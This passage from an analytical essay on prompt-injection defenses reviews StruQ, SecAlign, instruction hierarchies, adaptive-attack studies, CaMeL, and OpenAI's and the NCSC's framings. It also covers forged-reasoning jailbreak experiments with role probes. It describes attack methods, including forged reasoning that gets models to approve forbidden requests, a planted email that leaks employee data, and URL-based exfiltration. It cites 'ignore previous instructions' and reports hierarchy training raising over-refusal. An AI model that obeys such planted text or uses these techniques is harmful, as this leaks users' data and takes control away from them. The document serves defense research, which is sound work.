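| Faking a finished task | 96 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Prompts from a hacking contest | 52 | 0 | 38 | 0 |
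| TAP | 97 | 9 | 100 | 36 |
| GCG | 97 | 58 | 99 | 56 |

StruQ stopped nearly all handwritten attacks with almost no loss of usefulness, but did much worse against attacks that a program had tuned to the particular input. Chen and colleagues examined how TAP, one of these tuned attacks, succeeded and found that 68 percent of its injections were closely related in meaning to the user's real instruction. This fits poorly with the parser description, because a parameterized query works the same way whether or not the text in the slot is related to the command. The meaning of the text in the data evidently still affected how StruQ's models responded.

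A follow-up, *SecAlign*, by Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), blamed the training objective. StruQ shows the model the right answer but never the answer to avoid. SecAlign shows both. Suppose that the instruction is to write a Python function, the data describes a test for prime numbers, and an attacker has added a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The good answer *g* is the function, and the bad answer *b* is that dinosaurs are extinct. For an input *x*, training minimizes

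−log σ( β · [ log(π(*g* | *x*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*g* | *x*)) − log(π(*b* | *x*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*b* | *x*)) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π<sub>0</sub> the probability under the model it started from, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−z</sup>), and β is 0.1. At the start the two models agree, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the log probability of the dinosaur answer by 100 and leaves the function alone, the bracket is 100 and the loss drops to about 0.00005. The team needed no human labels, because the bad answer is simply the correct reply to a different question in the training set.

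SecAlign reduced the success rate of hand-written attacks to zero. The strongest of three automated attacks succeeded 89 percent of the time against the undefended chat version of Mistral 7B and 97 percent of the time against that of Llama-3 8B. StruQ lowered these rates to 27 and 45 percent, and SecAlign lowered them to 1 and 8 percent. The automated attacks ran directly on the defended models and did not resemble the training examples, so SecAlign did generalize to unfamiliar attacks. But these were general-purpose search methods that nobody had redesigned to exploit the way SecAlign works.

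In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a different analogy, the operating system. An operating system lets ordinary programs do much less than its kernel, the core of the system, but they argued that a language model runs every instruction as if it came from the kernel. They proposed ranking instructions by source, with the developer's system message at the top, the user's messages below it, and web pages and other tool outputs at the bottom.

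The model can't simply ignore all lower-ranked instructions, because some are reasonable, such as a user asking a car-sales bot to speak Spanish. It therefore had to learn to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones and disregard those that don't. To teach the first skill, the researchers split requests such as a 20-line poem in Spanish into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request. To teach the second, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting instruction, or to refuse if it could not go on. For simplicity, they trained the model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing the web.

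On GPT-3.5, this training raised resistance to attack by up to 63 percent. Resistance also rose by up to 34 percent for kinds of attack missing from the training data, such as jailbreaks and instructions planted in tools other than the browser. The test attacks were written by people, generated by attacking models, or taken from public games in which players try to extract a password. The trained model refused more harmless requests on two of the tests designed to provoke over-refusal. Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

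Wallace and colleagues began with operating systems, but their defense requires a judgment that no operating system makes. A processor checks a program's privileges without considering whether the program's request fits what the administrator wanted. Their model has to consider whether an instruction fits the user's purpose, so a persuasive case that it does can get the instruction accepted. Research on ranking instructions continues despite this weakness. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model on five levels and includes the severity of a violation in the loss.

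### Ranks without authority

A working instruction hierarchy should settle conflicts even when nobody is attacking. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, with two formatting rules that contradicted each other. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences and the user message fewer than five. When given only one rule, the models followed it between 75 and 91 percent of the time. When two rules conflicted, the share of answers that followed only the system message's rule ranged from 9.6 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B to 45.8 percent for GPT-4o mini.

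The models' own habits often determined which rule they followed, and could override the assigned ranks. All six, for example, leaned toward lowercase over capitals when neither rule had priority. Labeling the rules and stating in words which one came first helped far more than the role tags did, raising GPT-4o mini's obedience from 42.7 percent to as much as 80.7 percent. With the rules labeled, all six models obeyed 1 to 15 percentage points more often when that statement was in the user's message than when it was in the system message. If position conferred authority, the system message should have worked better. Later experiments on how models represent role tags help explain why it did not.

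Formatting conflicts are very different from attacks, and Geng and colleagues did not test instructions hidden in documents. The two OpenAI models they tested did best, which the researchers attribute to hierarchy training. The training probably has some effect, but in 2024 it had not produced a rule that the models reliably applied.

### Attackers who adapt

The first tests of these defenses mostly used existing attacks or standard search programs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group with members at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defenses against an attacker with knowledge of the target and a large computing budget. The twelve included spotlighting, StruQ, circuit breakers and Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with an improved version of SecAlign. The other eight were two prompting methods, four filters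 that screen text for attacks, and two detectors that rely on a test hidden from the attacker.

In each of their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes text, scores how close it came to working, and revises the promising attempts. In one version, reinforcement learning improves the attacking model during the attack. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per scenario. They tested most of the prompt-injection defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email to do office tasks and encounters a planted instruction to do something else. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers and $20,000 in prizes.

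Most of the twelve defenses failed more than 90 percent of the time. StruQ failed in every case tested, and circuit breakers failed on 100 percent of harmful requests. The table gives percentages for AgentDojo's fixed attack and the search attack. The last column gives the median number of tries before the first success, leaving out scenarios where the search never succeeded.

| Model and defense | Fixed attack | Search attack | Tries |
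|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, none | 35 | 100 | 14 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, trained as Meta SecAlign | 5 | 96 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 30 | 100 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 14 |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 0 | 75 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting | 0 | 47 | 73.5 |

The two Llama rows are the cleanest comparison, since Meta SecAlign is the same model with extra training. That training cut the fixed attack's success rate by six-sevenths, but this overstates the protection, because an attacker using the search needed only about 23 more tries.

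Nasr and colleagues give spotlighting slightly too little credit. They conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness, yet spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent. The drop may be noise, because the attack search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs. The version they describe also uses delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had advised against, so the datamarking and encoding versions may work better.

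The human attackers beat all 40 of the contest's challenges. In 29 scenarios that people and the search program both attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69 percent. The comparison favors people because many contestants could attempt each scenario, but a real product also faces many attackers.

Many of the successful texts presented the malicious action as a step that the user's task required, such as a log entry or an access check. Against StruQ, the attacking model mostly learned to write like a system prompt. The example that Nasr and colleagues print does this in ordinary words, without relying on StruQ's reserved tokens. These models followed text in the data position because it sounded like a command, whereas a database still treats a name that looks like a command as a name.

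Training had therefore given the models a tendency to discount text in certain positions, and other features of the text could outweigh that tendency. The parser description had correctly identified the missing separation between instructions and data, but it encouraged engineers to think that a marker and some training would supply it. A marker is enough in SQL because the parser is a fixed program that uses nothing else to separate the two, whereas a language model's response to a marker also depends on everything else it reads.

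### A boundary in ordinary code

Willison, having given up on parameterized prompts, suggested in April 2023 that developers use two models. One has access to tools and never reads untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text and has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea into CaMeL, which they presented in *Defeating prompt injections by design* (2025). CaMeL follows what Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call the code-then-execute pattern. They illustrate it with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. Before anything opens the calendar, a model turns the request into a short program:

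```
schedule = calendar.read(today)
message = LLM("format this data", schedule)
email.write(message, "john.doe@company.com")
```

Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. The first line fetches the calendar entries. Suppose one of them, an invitation from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The second line passes the entries to a model that can only process text. The instruction may take full control of the model's output, but the model cannot forward anything, so the attack can only produce a badly written message. The third line sends that message to John Doe, because the program fixed the recipient before it fetched the stranger's text.

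In the resignation case involving OpenAI's browser agent, a program for writing an out-of-office reply would have had no line that sends mail to the chief executive, so the planted email could have corrupted the reply but could not have made the program send a resignation letter.

The guarantee concerns which actions the system takes. Outside text cannot add a step to the program, however persuasive it is and however many times the attacker tries, as long as the software running the program works properly. Parameterized queries cured SQL injection because they have the same property. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their AgentDojo tests because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected.

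The guarantee doesn't cover the data that passes through the program. An attacker can still change what John Doe reads, and if the user asks the assistant to reply to whatever address an email contains, the attacker can supply the address. CaMeL tracks the flow of data as well as the order of steps, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think could help people check sensitive actions before they happen. The pattern also doesn't help users who paste an attacker's text into their own request, because the program comes from that request.

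These designs make agents less useful. Nobody can write a program in advance for a task like "do what my landlord's email asks", where the next step depends on what the agent reads. Nasr and colleagues say that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation, and doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building less general agents, and describe six patterns that share one rule: once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

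| Pattern | How it limits the model | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through those results |
| Plan then execute | Fixes its list of actions before reading anything | Change the content passed to those actions |
| Map-reduce | Examines each document in isolation and returns, say, yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
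| Dual model | Handles untrusted text only by reference, through a second model without tools | Change the values that the references stand for |
| Code then execute | Writes a full program before reading anything | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimization | Loses sight of the user's prompt before writing the final answer | Influence the steps before the prompt disappears |

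Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply these patterns to ten kinds of application. A customer-service bot with a dozen possible actions loses little usefulness under the first pattern. An email and calendar assistant needs one of the less restrictive patterns, which carries more risk.

CaMeL is the best defense to come from the parser description, and it clearly builds on defenses against SQL injection. It is weaker evidence that the description is true of the model, because a manager who thought of the agent as a gullible clerk could arrive at the same defense by fixing the clerk's tasks before the mail arrives. The defense works whether the model misparses a planted instruction or falls for it. StruQ and SecAlign depended more on the parser description, because they needed the model itself to behave like a parser, and adaptive attackers broke both.

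## Prompt injection described as deceiving an agent

In December 2025 the British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised developers to stop thinking of prompt injection as a kind of SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of the agency's technical directors, called the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. David C argued that parameterized queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, so a comparable fix for prompt injection may never exist. SQL injection became known in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before most websites adopted better defaults. The NCSC fears that products with built-in language models will go through a similar period of breaches.

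### The confused deputy

David C proposes viewing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a deputy is a program that holds privileges and uses them at other people's request. Suppose a company's compiler, which turns source code into runnable programs, records a charge for each job in a billing file that users aren't allowed to change. The compiler also lets users name a file for its error messages. If a user enters the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrites the company's records, because it carries out the user's request with its own permissions.

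Programmers can fix this by having the compiler open the billing file with its own permissions and the error file with the user's, so that the operating system rejects the user's choice. This works because the compiler has a record of which file name came from the user. A language model that has read a user's request and a stranger's email has no reliable record of which one led it to call a tool, so it cannot match permissions to requests in this way.

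David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have only the tools one would give a stranger. This is a coarser version of the compiler fix. It applies the lowest privileges to every action because nobody can tell which sentence caused an action.

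The NCSC's premise is mechanistic, but its new name for the model, a "deputy", describes an agent. The name implies very little about the model's mind, since the compiler in the example has no beliefs and nobody deceives it. Calling the model a deputy mainly shifts attention from the attacker's message to the deputy's authority.

The premise also supports the NCSC's position less than it seems to. A database handles only bytes too, and the boundary between commands and data comes from how its program processes them. Training can teach a network to process text differently depending on its source, as SecAlign partly did. A stronger argument for the NCSC's position is that nobody can check a learned boundary against every possible text.

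David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who can get text to the model has direct access to its tools. Ordinary code should limit what the system can do, and operators should log failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts. If the remaining risk is too high, developers should not use a language model. Marking untrusted text can make attacks harder, but filters for known phrases are a poor defense, because attackers can reword a command endlessly. David C also refers developers to CaMeL, even though that design grew out of the database comparison.

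### An employee whom strangers try to mislead

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the most effective attacks as social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away access or information. Early attackers could add a direct instruction to a Wikipedia article. As models became less likely to follow such instructions, attackers began to surround them with plausible stories.

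The essay's example is an email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025. It reads like a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring and lists routine tasks. It then states that the recipient's assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles and asks it to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50 percent of the time.

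This is the only success rate in the essay, and it covers one email combined with one user request. The user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new employee process. The planted instruction looks like part of such an open-ended task. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns users that broad instructions make it easier for hidden content to mislead an agent. OpenAI does not report how often a blunt command in the same email would have worked, so the 50 percent rate doesn't show that the story made the difference. Matched pairs of prompts, as in the Wharton persuasion experiments, could test whether it did.

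OpenAI also uses the social-engineering description to explain why "AI firewalls" usually miss these attacks. These firewalls are classifiers meant to separate malicious instructions from ordinary content in incoming text. Whether the email is malicious depends on whether the meeting took place and whether the company uses that compliance system. The classifier often lacks this context, so its task becomes as hard as detecting a lie.

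This differs from the NCSC's objection to filters, which concerns wording. A filter that recognized every rewording of "ignore previous instructions" would still miss a plausible false story. If OpenAI is right, a filter that can check the user's calendar should do better than one that reads only the email. This would be easy to test.

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer sets rules but expects some customers to lie or make threats. It uses ordinary software to cap refunds and flag suspected phishing, so that a worker who is fooled can do only limited damage. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls should apply to a human in the agent's position, and build those.

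### Safe Url

OpenAI combines this comparison with source-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security. An attack needs both a source, which is a way for the attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the example, the inbox is the source, and the ability to submit data to an outside website is the sink.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how a check called Safe Url guards one kind of sink. A web address can carry data as well as a destination. Suppose a planted instruction gets the agent to load an image from `attacker.example/collect?data=`, with the user's home address added at the end. The attacker's server logs the full web address, so the attacker learns where the user lives even if the agent writes nothing suspicious in the chat.

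A list of trusted websites would not reliably prevent this, because some trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI instead uses an index of URLs that a crawler with no access to users' conversations has found on the public web. The agent can load a page or image automatically only if its exact URL is in the index. If the URL is missing, as one containing the user's home address almost certainly would be, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

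The check works regardless of how convincing the email was, but it has gaps. OpenAI claims only that a public address is much less likely to contain private data. An attacker could publish one page for each letter of the alphabet, wait for the crawler to record them all, and have the agent open them in an order that spells out a name. Every address would pass unless another safeguard detected the sequence. Safe Url also doesn't protect against misleading or harmful content on a page the agent loads.

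OpenAI reports no attack success rate with or without Safe Url. It says the agent refuses most known attempts to extract data before they reach the check, but gives no number. There is also little evidence that the social-engineering description led to the defense. OpenAI's account of the check came out six weeks before the essay and justified the check in terms of addresses, redirects and server logs. The comparison to social engineering may still have influenced the engineers, since OpenAI was already likening prompt injections to scams in December 2025.

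### Judgment at the drive-through

Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, by the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, tries to explain why people resist tricks that work on models. A drive-through worker will not empty the cash drawer for a customer who orders a burger and adds "ignore previous instructions". Schneier and Raghavan credit instincts about risk, norms learned from dealing with other people, and training in workplace procedures. These let the worker consider who is making a request and whether it is appropriate in the job. People also have an "interruption reflex" that makes them stop and reconsider when something feels off.

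In Schneier and Raghavan's view, language models reduce these kinds of context to similarities between texts. A model will answer no if asked whether a restaurant worker should give a customer all the money, but it cannot distinguish running a drive-through from answering a hypothetical question. Developers also train models to give an answer rather than reply that they don't know, to please the user, and to handle average cases, although security depends on unusual ones. Schneier and Raghavan acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the weakness comes from how the models work and how much from training.

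Schneier and Raghavan's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and one anecdote weakens their contrast between models and people. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man phoned fast-food restaurants posing as a police officer and talked managers into strip-searching employees. A patient liar can fool people too, so the difference may be one of degree, which they do not measure. They write that models fall for flattery, groupthink and false urgency that "wouldn't fool a third-grader". In the Wharton experiments, the closest equivalents to these tactics made models more compliant but still often failed.

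The interruption reflex is the most practical part of the argument, because developers can give an agent a version of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of a written policy on when an agent should stop and ask the user for approval. The policy cut the rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8 to 4.3 percent for the newer GPT-6 Astra. It did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3 percent without the policy and 4.5 percent with it. These results show that a written rule can make a model pause. The difficulty in the tests came from ambiguous instructions and complex permissions rather than planted commands, so they did not establish whether a model would still pause after an attacker's email claimed that the user had already approved.

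### Comparison with least privilege

Some defenses against prompt injection do not require a theory of why the model fails. Security engineers have long given programs only the permissions their tasks require, a practice called the principle of least privilege. Atlas's logged-out mode follows this principle, as does a mail reader that cannot transfer money. Schneier and Raghavan similarly advise training the drive-through system narrowly on food orders and having it pass anything else to a manager.

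The comparison with an employee is more useful when the agent needs a dangerous permission to do its job. An assistant that answers email must be able to send it, and least privilege alone gives little guidance on preventing misuse of that permission. Companies have long faced this problem with their staff, so they cap the amount one person can pay out, require a second signature on large payments, and confirm unusual requests by calling a number they already have. An agent's developer can copy all of these controls.

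The comparison also helps testers choose attacks. In the adaptive-attack study by Nasr and colleagues, many successful texts presented the malicious action as a step the task required, and a tester who thinks like a con artist would try such texts early. But thinking only this way would miss mistakes that no employee would make. David C gives the example of an applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it. A human recruiter normally wouldn't see the text, and probably wouldn't obey it if they did. Schneier and Raghavan mention forbidden requests that models refuse as plain text but may accept as ASCII art, where the words are drawn with keyboard characters.

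Even Safe Url is a poor fit for the question OpenAI recommends, which is what controls a clerk would need. A deceived clerk might email a customer's details to a stranger but would not leak them by loading a picture, so a developer who asked only that question could easily overlook image loading. The developer would find it by listing every way data can leave the system, as source-sink analysis requires.

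Prompt injection also differs from a con in scale. A con artist has to deceive each clerk separately, and a clerk who becomes suspicious can warn the others. Text that fools one copy of a model may fool many copies, and an attacker can often try again on a fresh copy that has no memory of earlier attempts. A refund cap on each agent would then be too weak, and the company would also need a cap on total refunds across all its agents.

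The NCSC's assumption that attackers have direct access to the tools avoids these errors because it doesn't depend on predicting which texts will fool the model. However, a developer who followed it strictly could not let an agent send mail after reading a stranger's message. The approach in OpenAI's essay allows more useful agents but relies on training to keep successful attacks rare.

### Injection rates in autumn 2026

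Training has made successful attacks much rarer. OpenAI trains and tests its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. According to the September card for GPT-6 Astra, resistance to instructions planted in third-party content rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent in OpenAI's internal tests, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, to roughly one in 480. Resistance to users who try to override the developer's instructions reached 99.99 percent. Cross (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that in October GPT-6 Sol matched Astra's resistance to user overrides but failed about one time in 35 on planted instructions. The choice of model therefore still matters a great deal for an agent that reads strangers' text.

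The security company Gray Swan also tested Astra, using 1,810 attacks selected from its arenas earlier in 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, about a threefold improvement. The two tests count success differently, so the eighteenfold and threefold figures are not strictly comparable, but one would expect a gap in this direction if training against GPT-Red protects best against GPT-Red itself. The attacks also predate Astra's release, so the results do not show how it would do against attackers who had adapted to it.

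A third test resembles prompt injection, although OpenAI lists it under communication between agents. An agent on a browsing task could reach a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52 percent of runs and Astra in none.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Results from different companies are hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests for a spring 2026 model included an internal set of 129 browser environments, while OpenAI used an internal test of connectors, which link a model to other services. OpenAI has since dropped the connectors test because recent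 models score too high for it to be informative.

OpenAI's internal figures measure how well the trained model resists planted instructions. The Gray Swan figure is for a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", so it may also reflect some added protection. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. If its injection tests also left out those safeguards, they too mainly measure the model's own resistance.

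None of these results shows how often Safe Url stops a leak or how often users catch an attack when the agent asks for confirmation. The essay on social engineering advises developers to assume that some attacks will fool the agent and to limit the damage, but the published rates measure how often the agent is fooled. OpenAI could test the advice by running attacks known to take over the agent, with the outer controls on and off, and counting how many cause harm in each case.

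## An experiment that separates argument from style

The deceptive email in OpenAI's essay gave the agent a reason to act and also read like ordinary office mail, so we can't tell from its success which of the two mattered. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) varied them separately in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, the closest study yet to a direct test of the intentional and mechanistic descriptions.

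Ye and colleagues attacked reasoning models with outside text that imitates the model's own reasoning. A reasoning model writes its steps between role tags reserved for them, and its later text normally follows from the conclusions it reached there. The researchers had another language model write passages in the target's reasoning style, each concluding that a forbidden request was acceptable. They put these passages in a user's message or a web page, so the tags around them correctly marked them as text from a user or a tool.

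The first experiment used 313 harmful requests to test six OpenAI models from 2025. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4 percent of the time. Forged reasoning succeeded about 60 percent of the time overall. Its success rate was above 80 percent on o4-mini and two open gpt-oss models, and between 17 and 52 percent on three versions of GPT-5. In a second experiment, an agent had to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked 26 percent of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2 percent of the time against the other models. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56 and 70 percent.

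### Absurd reasons and ordinary prose

If a model is persuaded by reasons, it should respond more to good reasons than to silly ones, and about equally to the same reasons in different words. If it instead identifies speakers by surface cues, it should act on any passage that sounds like its own reasoning, however bad the reasons are, and stop when the passage is reworded so that it no longer sounds that way.

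Ye and colleagues replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as the user wearing a green shirt or having a lucky coin. The absurd versions succeeded 60 percent of the time and the plausible ones 63 percent.

This result alone would not refute the intentional description. Both versions cited a supposed policy that permitted the request, and an obedient clerk may follow a silly rule because it is a rule. The test of style is harder to explain this way, since a clerk who followed the policy in one wording should also follow it in another. The language model that had written the forgeries was told to restate each one in ordinary prose without changing the content. Their success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent, with a large drop on every model.

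A rewrite can weaken an argument by accident, so it helps that Ye and colleagues also changed one feature at a time on gpt-oss-20b.

| Change to the forged passage | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 61 |
| Different pronouns | 58 |
| One typical two-word phrase replaced | 42 |
| Five typical phrases replaced | 42 |
| Ordinary sentence structure | 26 |
| Full restatement | 10 |

Replacing one stock phrase cut the success rate by 19 percentage points, even though the argument stayed the same. The differences between the rows are more informative than the rates themselves, because this model's success rate in the main experiment was above 80 percent.

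The two experiments leave out one combination, an absurd argument in ordinary prose. If it succeeded less often than a plausible argument in ordinary prose, that would show that the reasons matter even without the style. The remaining 10 percent success rate leaves a little room for such a difference, since plain requests succeeded less often.

### How the role probes work

Ye and colleagues attribute the results to "role confusion", in which a network represents text as coming from the source it sounds like instead of the source marked by its tags. To measure this, they built probes for five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant (the visible answer) and tool.

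They started with 250 passages of web text that had nothing to do with chatbots. They made five copies of each and wrapped each copy in a different role's tags. They then ran all the copies through the model and recorded the activations at every token of the passage, leaving out the tags themselves. Finally, they trained a linear classifier to tell from a token's activations which tags surrounded it. For activations *h*, the classifier gives role *r* the probability

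*P*(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*<sub>r</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>r</sub>) / Σ<sub>s</sub> exp(*w*<sub>s</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>s</sub>)

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles. A token with a probability of 0.85 for reasoning has a reasoning score of 85 percent.

The identical copies remove content as a confound. In real conversations, user tags usually surround questions and reasoning tags surround analysis, so a probe could learn to recognize questions without learning anything about tags. When the same advertisement for a barbecue class appears in all five sets of tags, the probe cannot use its wording to tell them apart. Ye and colleagues also added filler text so that a passage's position would not reveal its role.

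*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) shows what can happen without such controls. On Qwen3-8B, a standard injection probe flagged 98 percent of harmless texts that resembled attacks. A probe whose training data included such harmless texts flagged 6 percent.

Ye and colleagues first tried their probes on a conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85 percent, compared with 3 percent for the user's text. When they removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83 percent. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85 percent, and its user score was only 2 percent.

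They then imitated a prompt injection by putting user-style text inside tool tags, using 200 conversations and four open models. If the tags determined the role, the user score would fall to about zero and the tool score would rise to about 100 percent.

| Model | User score in user tags (%) | User score in tool tags (%) | Tool score in tool tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
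| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

The probes could learn only from tags, so their response to style shows that tags and style push the activations in overlapping directions. But the network may still hold the information from the tag in another direction, so the evidence does not establish Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the activations.

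The probes also help explain why models so often follow the user when system and user messages conflict. On gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the input had a system score near 100 percent, and the score declined as the text went on. A correctly tagged system message that began 100 tokens in scored only 5 percent. The model seems to identify system messages mostly by position.

Tags still have some effect on behavior. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open models on conflicting instructions, keeping the wording fixed and varying position and role. When two conflicting instructions shared a message and the model followed one of them, it followed the first 72 to 95 percent of the time. But in formatting, ordering and refusal tasks, the gpt-oss models followed an operator's rule 11 to 26 percentage points more often when it appeared in the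 developer message than when it appeared as labeled text in a user message.

### Predicting which attacks succeed

Ye and colleagues next tested whether the scores, taken before the model had written anything, predicted success. They scored 626 jailbreak attempts, half with forged reasoning in its original style and half with the restated version. Success rose from 9 percent in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90 percent in the highest. Part of this rise repeats the result of the style experiment, since the two halves differed in style by design. But the scores also tracked the smaller changes. Across the six rows of the table of rewrites, the reasoning score fell from 79 to 75, 65, 60, 42 and 20 percent, and success fell with it.

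For ordinary prompt injections, Ye and colleagues put the same command in 212 different frames, some of which stated that the text came from the user. In 1,000 attacks on an agent running gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2 percent in the group with the lowest user scores to 70 percent in the group with the highest. Frames that claim to come from the user might just be better attacks, so they used a regression to control for the role each frame claimed. A ten-point rise in the user score still multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, which would raise a 20 percent chance to 31 percent.

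These experiments changed the text and not the activations, so they don't show that the state the probe detects causes the model to obey. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that a direction in the activations can predict a model's behavior well and still have little effect on it. On Llama-3.1 8B, a probe predicted whether the model would follow the system message or the user with 97 percent balanced accuracy. On four such conflicts, pushing the activations along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised the rate at which the model followed the system message only from 13.2 to 15.6 percent. Pushing along the average of four less accurate probes raised it to 53.0 percent.

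### What kind of persuasion the result counts against

The ablations are strong evidence that the models did not weigh the forged argument, but weaker evidence that they were not persuaded at all, because people also yield to signs of authority without weighing reasons. The restaurant managers who obeyed a caller posing as a police officer were not given a good argument either, and an expert's name raised compliance in the Wharton experiments.

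Ye and colleagues also use intentional language. They write that models mistake the forgery for their own thoughts, and they explain in a plain-language account of the study that the model does not resist, because "it thinks it already decided". On this description, the model falsely believes that it wrote a passage and acts sensibly given that belief. The description fits the result with absurd reasons, since people rarely recheck a decision they think they have already made.

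The intentional description helps predict what a model does once it has misidentified the source of a text, but predicting which texts will cause that mistake takes the mechanistic description. In gpt-oss-20b, one common word strongly raised the reasoning score only when no space came before it, because in this model's format reasoning begins directly after a tag. Studying how people deceive each other would not lead anyone to check for a missing space. The human comparison is also loose, since someone fooled by a fake policeman doesn't mistake the policeman's words for their own thoughts.

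The result may not extend to other attacks. In their plain-language account, Ye and colleagues call most jailbreaks "fundamentally persuasion" and say that such jailbreaks work less well as the request gets more harmful, though they give no figures. The choice of models could also have exaggerated the effect, because OpenAI had used deliberative alignment to teach three of the six to settle safety questions in their reasoning. But this can't fully explain the effect, since the same attack succeeded 74 to 92 percent of the time on three models from other companies.

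### Perceiving a role and memorizing an attack

According to Ye and colleagues, a model can resist a planted command in two ways. It may perceive the role, meaning it recognizes a web page as tool output and so treats everything in it as data. Or it may have memorized the attack, for example because its training included many commands to upload secret files. Perception should work however the command is worded, while memorization should fail once an attacker finds an unfamiliar wording. Ye and colleagues infer that current defenses rely on memorization, because human attackers who adapt still succeed against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

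A model that mistakes a command for the user's could still refuse it because the command would harm the user or is unrelated to the task. Ye and colleagues object that a model relying on such judgments must also be suspicious of legitimate requests, and that control passes from the user to the model. They report, in an account last updated in June 2026, that the leading closed models can now mostly resist forged reasoning, but seem to do so by distrusting their own reasoning when it sounds unfamiliar.

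*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such training generalizes, using tool output that poses as the user by imitating either a user's style or the markers that separate messages. The software around a model never converts outside text into a real marker, so a model could always find the true source of a text by looking back to the latest real marker. The table shows how each imitation affects three possible rules for identifying the source.

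| What the model relies on | Imitated style | Imitated markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style and content | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
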